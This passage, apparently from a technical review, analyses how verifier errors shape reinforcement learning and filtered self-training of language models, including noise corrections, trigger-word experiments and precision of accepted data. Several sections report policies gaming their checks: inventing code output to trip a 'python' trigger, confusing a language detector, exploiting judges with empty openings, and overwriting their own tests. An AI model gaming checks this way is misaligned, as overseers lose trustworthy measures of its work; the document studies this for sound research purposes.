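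Neither correction adds information about which verdicts were wrong. When error rates are the same everywhere, the backward correction multiplies the average gradient by $1/J$, and the forward correction subtracts a constant from every verdict, which doesn't affect the average gradient. GRPO's normalization cancels both changes, so the corrections have to come after it.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with Dr. GRPO, where it amounts to dividing every advantage by $J$. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised accuracy from 59.84% to 71.04% at $J = 0.7$, above the noise-free run's 65.69%. At $J = 0.1$, it recovered less than 4 of the 30.7 points lost. Dividing by $J$ increases the reward relative to the KL penalty, so the corrected run may have beaten the noise-free run because the original balance between the two was poor. If so, the penalty mattered more in practice than the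 one-prompt formula implies.

For ordinary GRPO, the paper also replaces the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts with an estimate of the clean one. With each of two reward models as the verifier, the full correction improved Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, by 2.7 and 2.8 points. By the paper's argument, correcting the verdicts without adjusting the standard deviation should have no effect, yet in the same experiment accuracy changed by −3.7 points with one reward model and +0.8 with the other. Differences of a few points can evidently arise between runs whose updates are mathematically the same, so gains of this size call for caution.

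Estimating the rates also becomes harder as the verifier gets worse. To measure $J$ to within a relative error $\delta$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\log\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

labeled examples each of correct and wrong outputs. For 10% precision with 95% probability, this is about 900 of each when $J$ is near 1 and 22,000 when $J = 0.2$. A mistake in the estimate does limited damage if one pair of rates applies to every prompt, since it only changes the size of the updates.

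The more serious assumption is that errors depend only on correctness. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates from correct solutions and from incorrect ones they made by altering numbers. By these estimates, $J$ was 0.59 for the AceMath reward model and 0.46 for the other one. Yet without correction, both policies did worse when trained with AceMath. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with it and 64.0% with the other model. Either the error rates were different on the policies' own outputs or the errors were not random.

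Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. But when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. In that case, whether a wrong answer passes depends on which wrong answer it is, which a single average rate cannot represent. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to produce.

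## Which verifier mistakes does the policy learn?

Larger samples do not average out a systematic error, because the error is part of the average. The verifier's score $V$ depends on $v(x,y)$, the probability that it accepts output $y$, and a systematic error changes that probability for some outputs and not for others. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and also every wrong output that contains a certain word, the *trigger*. Then

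$$V(\pi) = O(\pi) + W(\pi), \qquad \nabla V = \nabla O + \nabla W,$$

where $W$ is the share of outputs that are wrong and contain the trigger. If $W$ is 2%, a sample of 100 outputs estimates it with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 with a standard error of 0.14. The larger sample makes each step follow $\nabla W$ more accurately, and $\nabla W$ points toward wrong outputs with the trigger.

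The theory of random errors does not predict this. The verifier in the example has no false negatives, so Youden's J is one minus the false positive rate and cannot be negative. If its errors were random, the policy might learn slowly or not at all, but it would not get worse.

### Four outcomes on one arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track the oracle reward at every step while training on deliberately corrupted verdicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four outputs per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a clean verifier.

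They sort the runs into four outcomes. In an *ideal* run, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a *delayed* run, the oracle reward lags behind that of an ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a *plateau*, the oracle reward rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
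|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
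| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delay" understates the effect on OLMo of rejecting half its correct answers, since it was still 13.5 points behind the clean run at the end. But the contrast with systematic false positives is large, and the plateaus and collapses recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

The plateaus come from a loss of training signal. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences within each group to learn from. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" still solved 90.0% of problems, against 91.0% for the clean run, while the model trained on "python" solved 4.0%.

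The two trigger words had such different effects because each led the models into a different way of answering. Outputs that began with "Certainly" continued with ordinary, mostly correct reasoning. In the "python" runs, the models could have added the word to an ordinary solution, but instead they learned to write code and make up its output.

A policy can avoid systematic false negatives by changing how it answers. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. The policy needs some accepted outputs to learn from, so it learns nothing in a subject where the verifier rejects everything.

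False negatives in ordinary checkers can do more lasting damage than these experiments suggest. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were actually correct. The checker had rejected most of these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Training with such errors slowed early learning and ended at 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when a second model corrected the errors.

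### How false positives can lower the success rate

Accepting some wrong outputs doesn't necessarily make a policy worse if every correct output still passes. Suppose a round removed all rejected outputs and multiplied the probability of every accepted one by the same factor. A success rate of $O$ would become $O/(O+W)$, which is never lower than $O$. With this update, the "python" rule would at worst cause a plateau.

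A language model cannot adjust each text separately, though, because changing one output also affects similar ones. Suppose a model writes in two styles. Plain reasoning is correct 30% of the time. Code with an invented result is correct 2% of the time and makes up only 1% of outputs, but it always contains the trigger. Suppose each round of training reweights the styles in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them, without improving accuracy within either style.

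| Round | Outputs with code | Accepted | Correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 14.5% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 3.9% | 95.1% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 99.5% |

The verifier starts with a J of 0.986, which would be excellent if its errors were random. But it always rewards the trigger, so the odds of using code grow by a factor of 3.3 per round. Making the trigger rarer does not delay this much. Code takes about four rounds to reach half of all outputs from a starting share of 1%, and about twelve from one in a million, provided the policy samples it at all.

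Real training also improves plain reasoning, so the outcome depends on whether it improves before the trigger spreads. Once plain reasoning is 95% correct, the odds of using code grow by only about 5% per round. A trigger that is still rare by then may stay too rare to matter before the run ends, but if it has already spread, the policy has few plain outputs left from which to learn arithmetic.

The race also explains what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger unreliable. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run recovered after about step 100. When it worked 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it and training was close to ideal. A trigger that works half the time earns about as much reward as reasoning that is correct half the time, so a policy that gets past 50% accuracy does better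 without it. Both models exceeded 80% accuracy in clean training, so reasoning could also earn more than the 80% trigger, but it could not earn more than a trigger that always works.

### Predicting the damage from a trigger

To see beforehand which triggers will do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y \text{ contains } t\big],$$

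where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under the overseer's verdicts. It is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than average, and negative if they are correct less often.

They measured this on 9,216 outputs from the untrained model, for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then did 51 training runs, each with a different one of these phrases as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, and the rare ones became more common as the model learned to answer correctly. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common ones caused collapse, while the rare ones faded and training went almost normally.

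Gupta and Joshi condense the result into a product, the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, and four runs that they describe in detail show why:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
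| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The final reward is highest when the product is close to zero. Doubling a small negative product turns nearly normal training into complete collapse. The product's sign indicates the type of damage, and its size roughly indicates the risk.

A product of frequency and advantage does describe how fast a behavior spreads, but it uses a different advantage. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the rate from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by exactly

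$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = f\,(\bar\omega_s - 1),$$

where $f$ is the trait's current frequency and $\bar\omega_s$ is the average of $\omega$ over outputs that have it. If each update raises an output's log-probability by a small constant $\kappa$ times its advantage, this is approximately $\kappa f \bar A$. Here $\bar A$ is the trait's average advantage under the verifier actually used in training.

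The verifier's advantage measures how strongly training favors a trigger, and the overseer's advantage measures how the true success rate changes if the trigger spreads. For a trigger that always works, $\bar A$ is never negative, so "let me verify" cannot have faded because of its own rewards. More likely, learning to answer correctly shifted the model toward a style that happened not to use the phrase.

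Conversely, a trait may spread because it tends to accompany correct answers, even if the verifier never rewards it directly. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In their simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that correlated positively with answer quality spread, and those that correlated negatively declined. A trait that no answer displayed could neither spread nor decline. They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and the Price equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Hitchhiking may explain why a rare phrase like "add the first" spread far enough to cause a plateau.

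Other groups are trying to make such predictions for full-scale training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how reinforcement learning will change a behavior from its frequency after supervised fine-tuning and its average advantage. The report fits a single learning constant to one run, compares the predictions with 318 other runs, and finds that frequency and advantage together predict better than the starting model alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. One aim is to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that experiments can test.

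#### Limits of the predictor

The tests with phrases cover a narrow range of frequencies, and Egashira and colleagues chose phrases partly because single words gave less consistent results. They also report that a run can collapse completely even when the false positive rate starts very low, which fits poorly with the finding that rare harmful phrases fade. In the two-style example, either outcome is possible, depending on how quickly the model learns to solve the problems properly.

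It also matters whether a verifier's errors are symmetric. Egashira and colleagues took the rule that accepts approximate answers and kept only the half of its range above or below the true answer. The new rule accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A symmetric range rewards guesses on both sides, while a one-sided range steadily pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate, much as a biased filter pulls a regression model toward the verifier's centre.

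The same error can also have different effects on different starting models. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no damage. But a verifier that accepted approximate answers made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.0001, while the same kind of error only caused plateaus in the base models. The instruction-tuned model could already produce nearly correct answers, so it gained little extra reward from exact ones.

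Some triggers are hard for the policy to produce. When the verifier accepted any output whose length fell in a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The results were worst for a range near 300, about the average output length in clean training.

### Test suites and answer keys

Errors in ordinary test suites behave differently from planted trigger words. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard benchmark. One set of runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The two sets were otherwise the same, each with five seeds and 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

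The original tests accepted enough extra programs to inflate the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger test suite scored just 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the difference was at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence. This puts an upper limit on the average harm but doesn't rule out some harm. In Zhang's follow-up with two other small models, the difference also stayed within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points.

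Not all of the extra reward went to bad programs. An audit of all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment found that about 48% were definitely wrong programs. Most of the rest are not clear evidence of a fault in the original tests, because the larger test suite also has errors.

The policy apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The false positive rate stayed level from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling 16 programs per task before training and counting those that passed only the original tests. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded during training.

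One likely reason for the limited harm is that each false positive earns a reward on only one task. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one weak test suite, but writing such programs doesn't help the policy pass others. By contrast, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so every batch reinforced the same behavior.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of training, extends this idea to *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of using a behavior that scores well on one kind of task. A strategy that works on every task has a larger advantage when the training tasks are more varied. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start. If real models behave this way, a policy could learn to look for verifier errors in general, so a collection of unrelated errors might be less safe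 than Zhang's results suggest. Zhang's models were unlikely to show this because they had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one kind of task.

Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case between the leaky tests and the trigger words. With a wrong key, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative on that prompt whenever the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang used a model's own mistakes as the wrong keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. With several attempts per problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than the model they started from.

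Even with every key wrong, the result is steady damage rather than collapse. Reinforcing a specific mistake on one problem probably harms performance on other problems only where the same faulty reasoning applies. Checking the keys can also be difficult. Of the keys that were supposed to be wrong, 16.4% were right, because reference answers were incomplete or comparisons failed.

### Learned judges and chance

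Before most of the work on reasoning models, researchers knew that policies could exploit learned verifiers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) showed that as a policy optimizes against a learned reward model, the learned score keeps rising, while the true reward first rises and then falls. Collapse in the arithmetic experiments follows the same basic pattern, but the verifier there was a simple rule with one known fault.

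A judging model can have many faults that nobody has listed. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that gave credit to outputs that only looked like the start of a reasoned answer. During training, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same empty opening. They also describe a fine-tuned judge whose reward diverged from the true reward after about 450 steps. Fixed rules can also fail if they test something easier than the real task. A checker for a set of logic puzzles tested only the predicted labels, so models learned to list labels instead of working out the rule behind them.

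The outcome can vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed on mathematics problems within about 170 steps, mostly into outputs with no solution. An engineer who did only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the judge. With only ten runs, the true chance of collapse could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

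When the policy rarely produces the exploit at first, whether it learns the exploit depends partly on chance. If one output in 100,000 contains the exploit and each step draws 512 outputs, it has a 58% chance of appearing at least once in 170 steps. A common trigger appears in every batch, which may be why Egashira and colleagues saw the same outcomes with every seed.

How strongly the policy learns an exploit also depends on when it appears. If a judge wrongly accepts one output in a group of eight and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the accepted output an advantage of +2.65. If the other seven are correct, all eight pass and its advantage is zero. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces an exploit that appears while the policy still fails most problems, but might barely reinforce the same exploit a few hundred steps later.

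Experiments with deliberately added flaws show similar variation. Gupta and Joshi report that policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six biases that researchers had built into judges, and never exploited two others. In another study, where the policy could overwrite its own tests, researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A Llama model of similar size, fine-tuned in the same way, did not.

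### Error rates change with the policy

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but systematic errors become more or less common as the policy changes. In the arithmetic experiments, false positive rates rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, while the false negative rate of the verifier that rejected English fell from nearly 1. An error rate measured before training therefore applies to outputs that the policy may soon stop producing.

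A verifier can also accept a larger share of wrong solutions without any exploit, because better models make subtler mistakes. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had one fixed model judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate then levelled off, and the rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

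That comparison involves different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result in which another verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. They consider it plausible but unproven that verifiers with answer keys get worse in the same way.

The evidence is more direct when the verifier has no outside reference. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In medical training, the share of new checklist credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

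### What a filter leaves behind

Filtering can raise a verifier's false positive rate even if the policy learns no new mistakes. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct. Another 30% contain errors that the verifier misses only 5% of the time, and the last 10% contain errors that it always misses. If each round refits the model exactly to the accepted outputs, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Correct | Errors the verifier usually catches | Errors it always misses | False positive rate |
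|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 29% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 88% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 0.1% | 14.3% | 99% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% | 100% |

The model improves a great deal, then stops improving. By the end, the verifier cannot detect any of the remaining errors, and these errors are more common than they were at the start. J falls from 0.71 to zero, although the verifier has not changed.

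Rajput and colleagues make the same argument about a loop that corrects mistakes. A small student model answers each question, a verifier checks the answer, and a stronger teacher replaces any answer that the verifier rejects. The student then trains on the teacher's replacements. Errors that the verifier accepts never receive a correction, so the loop cannot distinguish them from correct answers. If the student starts with an error rate of $q_0$ and the verifier accepts a fraction $\beta_0$ of those errors, the theory puts a ceiling on the error rate that remains after many rounds:

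$$\varepsilon_\infty \lesssim q_0\beta_0.$$

With the figures in the table, this is $0.40 \times 0.29$, or about 11.5%, which is lower than the 14.3% from filtering alone because the teacher turns rejected answers into correct ones. The remaining error could be even lower if the corrections also help the student avoid mistakes the verifier misses.

Rajput and colleagues could not test this limit on real language models because their loop made every student worse. They suggest that training on the hardest examples, which were written in another model's style, damaged the students' output format. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%.

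## Does drawing more samples per round help when the verifier is imperfect?

With exact feedback, drawing more samples reduces noise, and the only drawback is the extra computation. In filtered self-training, extra draws also change which problems supply the training data. Problems that the policy solves easily yield accepted outputs after a few draws, so further draws mostly add problems that it rarely solves. On those problems, acceptance is much weaker evidence that an output is correct.

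### The precision of accepted data

The *precision* of a filter is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $s$, and the verifier has a false positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate $\rho^-$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-\rho^-)\,s}{(1-\rho^-)\,s + \rho^+(1-s)}.$$

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $(1-\rho^-)/\rho^+$. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, so this ratio is 18. On a problem the policy solves half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, and 95% of accepted outputs are correct. On a problem it solves once in a thousand tries, the odds rise from 1:999 to 18:999, and only 2% of accepted outputs are correct. Youden's J does not determine precision. A verifier that accepted 85% of correct outputs and no wrong ones would also have a J of 0.85, but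 everything it accepted would be correct.

The number of draws does not appear in the formula and affects only whether a problem contributes anything. The verifier accepts 5.1% of outputs on the hard problem, so the chance of at least one acceptance is 34% with eight draws and 96% with 64. The chance of accepting at least one correct output rises only from 0.7% to 5.6%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects. If the policy draws $N$ outputs and the system picks one accepted output at random, the probability of ending up with a correct one is

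$$\text{precision}\times\big[1-(1-a)^N\big],$$

where $a$ is the acceptance rate. The second factor approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so precision is the ceiling. Iyengar also shows that false positives lower this probability by at most $N$ times the false positive rate. They therefore do little harm when $N$ is small.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to measure how much a verifier improves on the model's unfiltered accuracy. In the example above, filtering adds 45 percentage points on the easy problem and less than 2 on the hard one.

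### How a larger harvest changes the mix

Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems of each kind and the loop keeps one accepted output per problem.

| Draws per problem | Easy problems contributing | Hard problems contributing | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 51 | 451 | 75 | 86% |
| 8 | 994 | 341 | 948 | 388 | 71% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 965 | 964 | 1,000 | 49% |

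Going from eight draws to 64 adds 16 correct examples and 612 wrong ones.

The limit of one output per problem causes this shift. If the loop kept every accepted output, precision would stay at 86% however many outputs it drew, because each easy problem would still supply about nine times as many examples as each hard one. Developers often set such a limit to keep easy problems from dominating the training set, but it also gives hard problems more weight.

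Extra draws can also help identify unreliable problems. With 64 draws, the verifier accepts about 30 outputs on an easy problem and three on a hard one. Dropping every problem with fewer than ten acceptances would remove nearly all the hard problems in this example, along with their few correct answers.

Real problem sets have a similar spread of difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average, but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With ten tries per problem, it therefore solves 61% of them, compared with the 96% expected if all were equally hard.

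In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models resample solutions to HumanEval's Python programming tasks until one passed the original unit tests, then checked it with a much larger test suite. Allowing more attempts produced more false positives, because the easy tasks were solved early and the remaining ones were harder. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Stroebl and colleagues expected the same problem to limit training on filtered outputs, but they did not train any models.

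A stronger policy does not necessarily solve this problem. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Overall precision can still rise, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. But on a task that a model solves 1% of the time, a false positive rate of 1.5% gives a precision of 40%, while a rate of 31% gives 3%. If the pattern holds within a training run, data from the hardest remaining problems becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

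### Keeping the highest-scoring output

Some loops use a verifier that gives a graded score and keep only the highest-scoring of $N$ outputs. The number of draws then affects precision even on a single problem, because drawing more outputs raises the score of the one selected. Iyengar proves that as $N$ grows, the selected output's chance of being correct approaches the precision at the top of the score range.

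Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, and a grader gives three scores:

| Score | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs | Precision at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| High | 79% | 18% | 81% |
| Top | 1% | 2% | 33% |

The grader is informative overall, but a few wrong outputs have a feature that earns the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight outputs raises accuracy from 50% to 76%, because top scores rarely appear in so few draws. Choosing from 64 gives only 52%, and with unlimited draws accuracy falls to 33%.

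More draws help if the highest scores are the most reliable. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 draws, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than accepting answers on a single judge's verdict. You therefore can't tell from a verifier's average accuracy whether best-of-$N$ selection is safe.

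### Three rounds with a strict filter

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed training experiments on filter precision. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write small video games from one-paragraph briefs. Each game is a complete project for the Godot engine, and one faulty script or missing file can break it. Their strict filter opens each project in the engine without a display and accepts it only if the engine exits normally and reports no parsing, loading or resource errors.

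The model was first fine-tuned on 111 reference projects. In each round, it wrote eight projects per training brief, and the filter kept up to two clean ones. Training then restarted from the base model, using the reference projects and the accepted ones. The test used 25 briefs from four kinds of game absent from training.

| Round | Projects that launch cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 tries | Projects that launch and follow the brief |
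|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

The launch rate rose on all 25 briefs. Repeating the training with three new seeds gave similar averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. A smaller 8-billion-parameter model also improved in every round, from 3.5% to 17.0%.

The last column comes from a separate judging model that played no part in training. It shows that the games did get better, but that the model improved most at what the filter checked. By these figures, the share of launched projects that also followed their brief fell from 57% at the start to 34% after three rounds. A project that launches but doesn't follow its brief is a false positive for an overseer who wants the game the brief describes.

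The loop mostly made rare successes common. On four briefs, the original fine-tuned model produced no clean project in 32 samples, but when Zhou and colleagues drew 512 more, it produced some for all four. The original model needed 25 to 35 samples to match the final model's chance of success with one.

To isolate the filter's effect, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient filter that only checked whether the engine could open the project and quit. This filter accepted 887 of the model's 888 training projects, while the strict filter accepted only 73. Both versions of the model trained on 67 accepted projects, but 54 of the 67 from the lenient filter were broken. Projects made by the model trained on that set launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, so the first-round gain disappeared.

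Other controls suggest that quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 67 duplicates of reference projects lowered the launch rate to 5.6%. Training on only eight accepted projects raised the rate to 11.3%, about half the gain from all 67 accepted projects. When the 67 projects came from a later, better model, the rate reached 22.4%.

### The return to precision

The game experiments used the same launch test for both filtering and measuring success, so the strict filter was perfect by that measure. Zhou and colleagues then used APPS, a set of programming problems with hidden unit tests, where they could vary precision directly. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. They kept the problems and the number of training programs (1,300) fixed, and replaced different shares of the correct programs with wrong ones.

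| Share of training programs that are correct | Gain on new problems, in points | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The averages cover 23 training seeds and 470 new problems. The return is nearly proportional to precision, but wrong programs do harm beyond displacing correct ones. In a separate test, training on 708 correct programs gave a success rate 0.91 points lower than training on 944 correct ones. Adding 236 wrong programs to the 708 widened the gap to 2.17 points, while adding 236 duplicates of correct programs closed it.

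If the proportional return also held in the two-difficulty example, a fixed number of training examples from the 64-draw harvest would return about 31% less than the same number from the eight-draw harvest. This estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed while they varied precision.

Precision also counts all wrong programs equally, but in a related comparison their effect depended on how close they came to passing all the tests. Training on programs that were merely valid Python produced no gain, while training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, produced a gain of 2.11 points. Fully correct programs produced a gain of 5.15 points. A more realistic lenient filter, which accepted both correct programs and wrong ones that passed at least half the tests, did only 0.98 points worse than the strict filter.

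*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that, with varied and demanding test suites, relaxing the standard to accept programs that passed 70% of the tests improved later performance by up to about one point at the same data size. A failed test may itself be wrong, in which case a strict rule discards good or unusual solutions. With weak tests, the lower threshold mostly admitted more bad programs.

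### False negatives in filtering

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of verifier error. They drew 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, with the same number from each problem in every set. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the success rate on new problems by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the filter changed the success rate by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63.

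False negatives did little harm here because one correct program could replace another, but they do increase the amount of sampling needed. If the filter rejects three quarters of correct outputs, the loop must draw about four times as many samples to collect the same number of correct ones. Drawing more samples can therefore compensate for this kind of verifier error.

That solution fails if the verifier rejects every correct output on a problem. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks that involved calling tools, changing data or editing code. The verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them. For the nine models whose records had enough detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything on their task. In one banking task, the verifier rejected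 all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query that was missing from its list of permitted tools. Drawing more solutions that used the query would not have helped. A problem drops out of the training set when its verifier rejects everything, whereas Zhou and colleagues' experiment kept every problem in.

### The same errors as rewards

False negatives do more harm when the verifier's verdicts are used as rewards than when they only filter the training data. GRPO makes a wrongly rejected output less likely, whereas a filter just leaves it out of the training set.

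This matters most on problems the policy has already solved. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, a perfect verifier leaves the policy unchanged, but a 25% false negative rate causes at least one wrong rejection in about 90% of such groups. If the errors are random, the resulting updates cancel on average but still add noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with GRPO, using 50 problems, 300 steps and eight seeds per setting. One verifier accepted 25% of wrong outputs, and another rejected 25% of correct ones, so both had a Youden's J of 0.75.

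| Verifier | Groups with identical rewards | Average gradient length | Training outputs that were actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 48.8% | 0.293 | 69.6% |
| 25% false positives | 36.7% | 0.318 | 62.9% |
| 25% false negatives | 14.1% | 0.405 | 60.8% |

False negatives produced the largest gradients and the lowest accuracy during training. This fits Rad and colleagues' equation, which predicts faster learning with only false positives once the success rate exceeds 50%. The evidence on new problems is weaker. The policy trained with false negatives scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false positives, but the 95% interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 points higher.

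### A fourfold harvest

Zhou and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples can make up for a worse filter. They sampled either eight or 32 programs per APPS problem, then applied either a strict filter, which kept programs that passed every test, or a partial filter, which kept those that passed at least half. Each of the four training sets contained 900 programs, and each setting had eight seeds.

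With the strict filter, drawing 32 samples instead of eight raised the success rate on new problems by 1.62 points, with gains in every seed. With the partial filter, the increase was 0.31 points, with an interval from −0.47 to +1.17. The strict filter with eight samples scored 1.78 points higher than the partial filter with 32.

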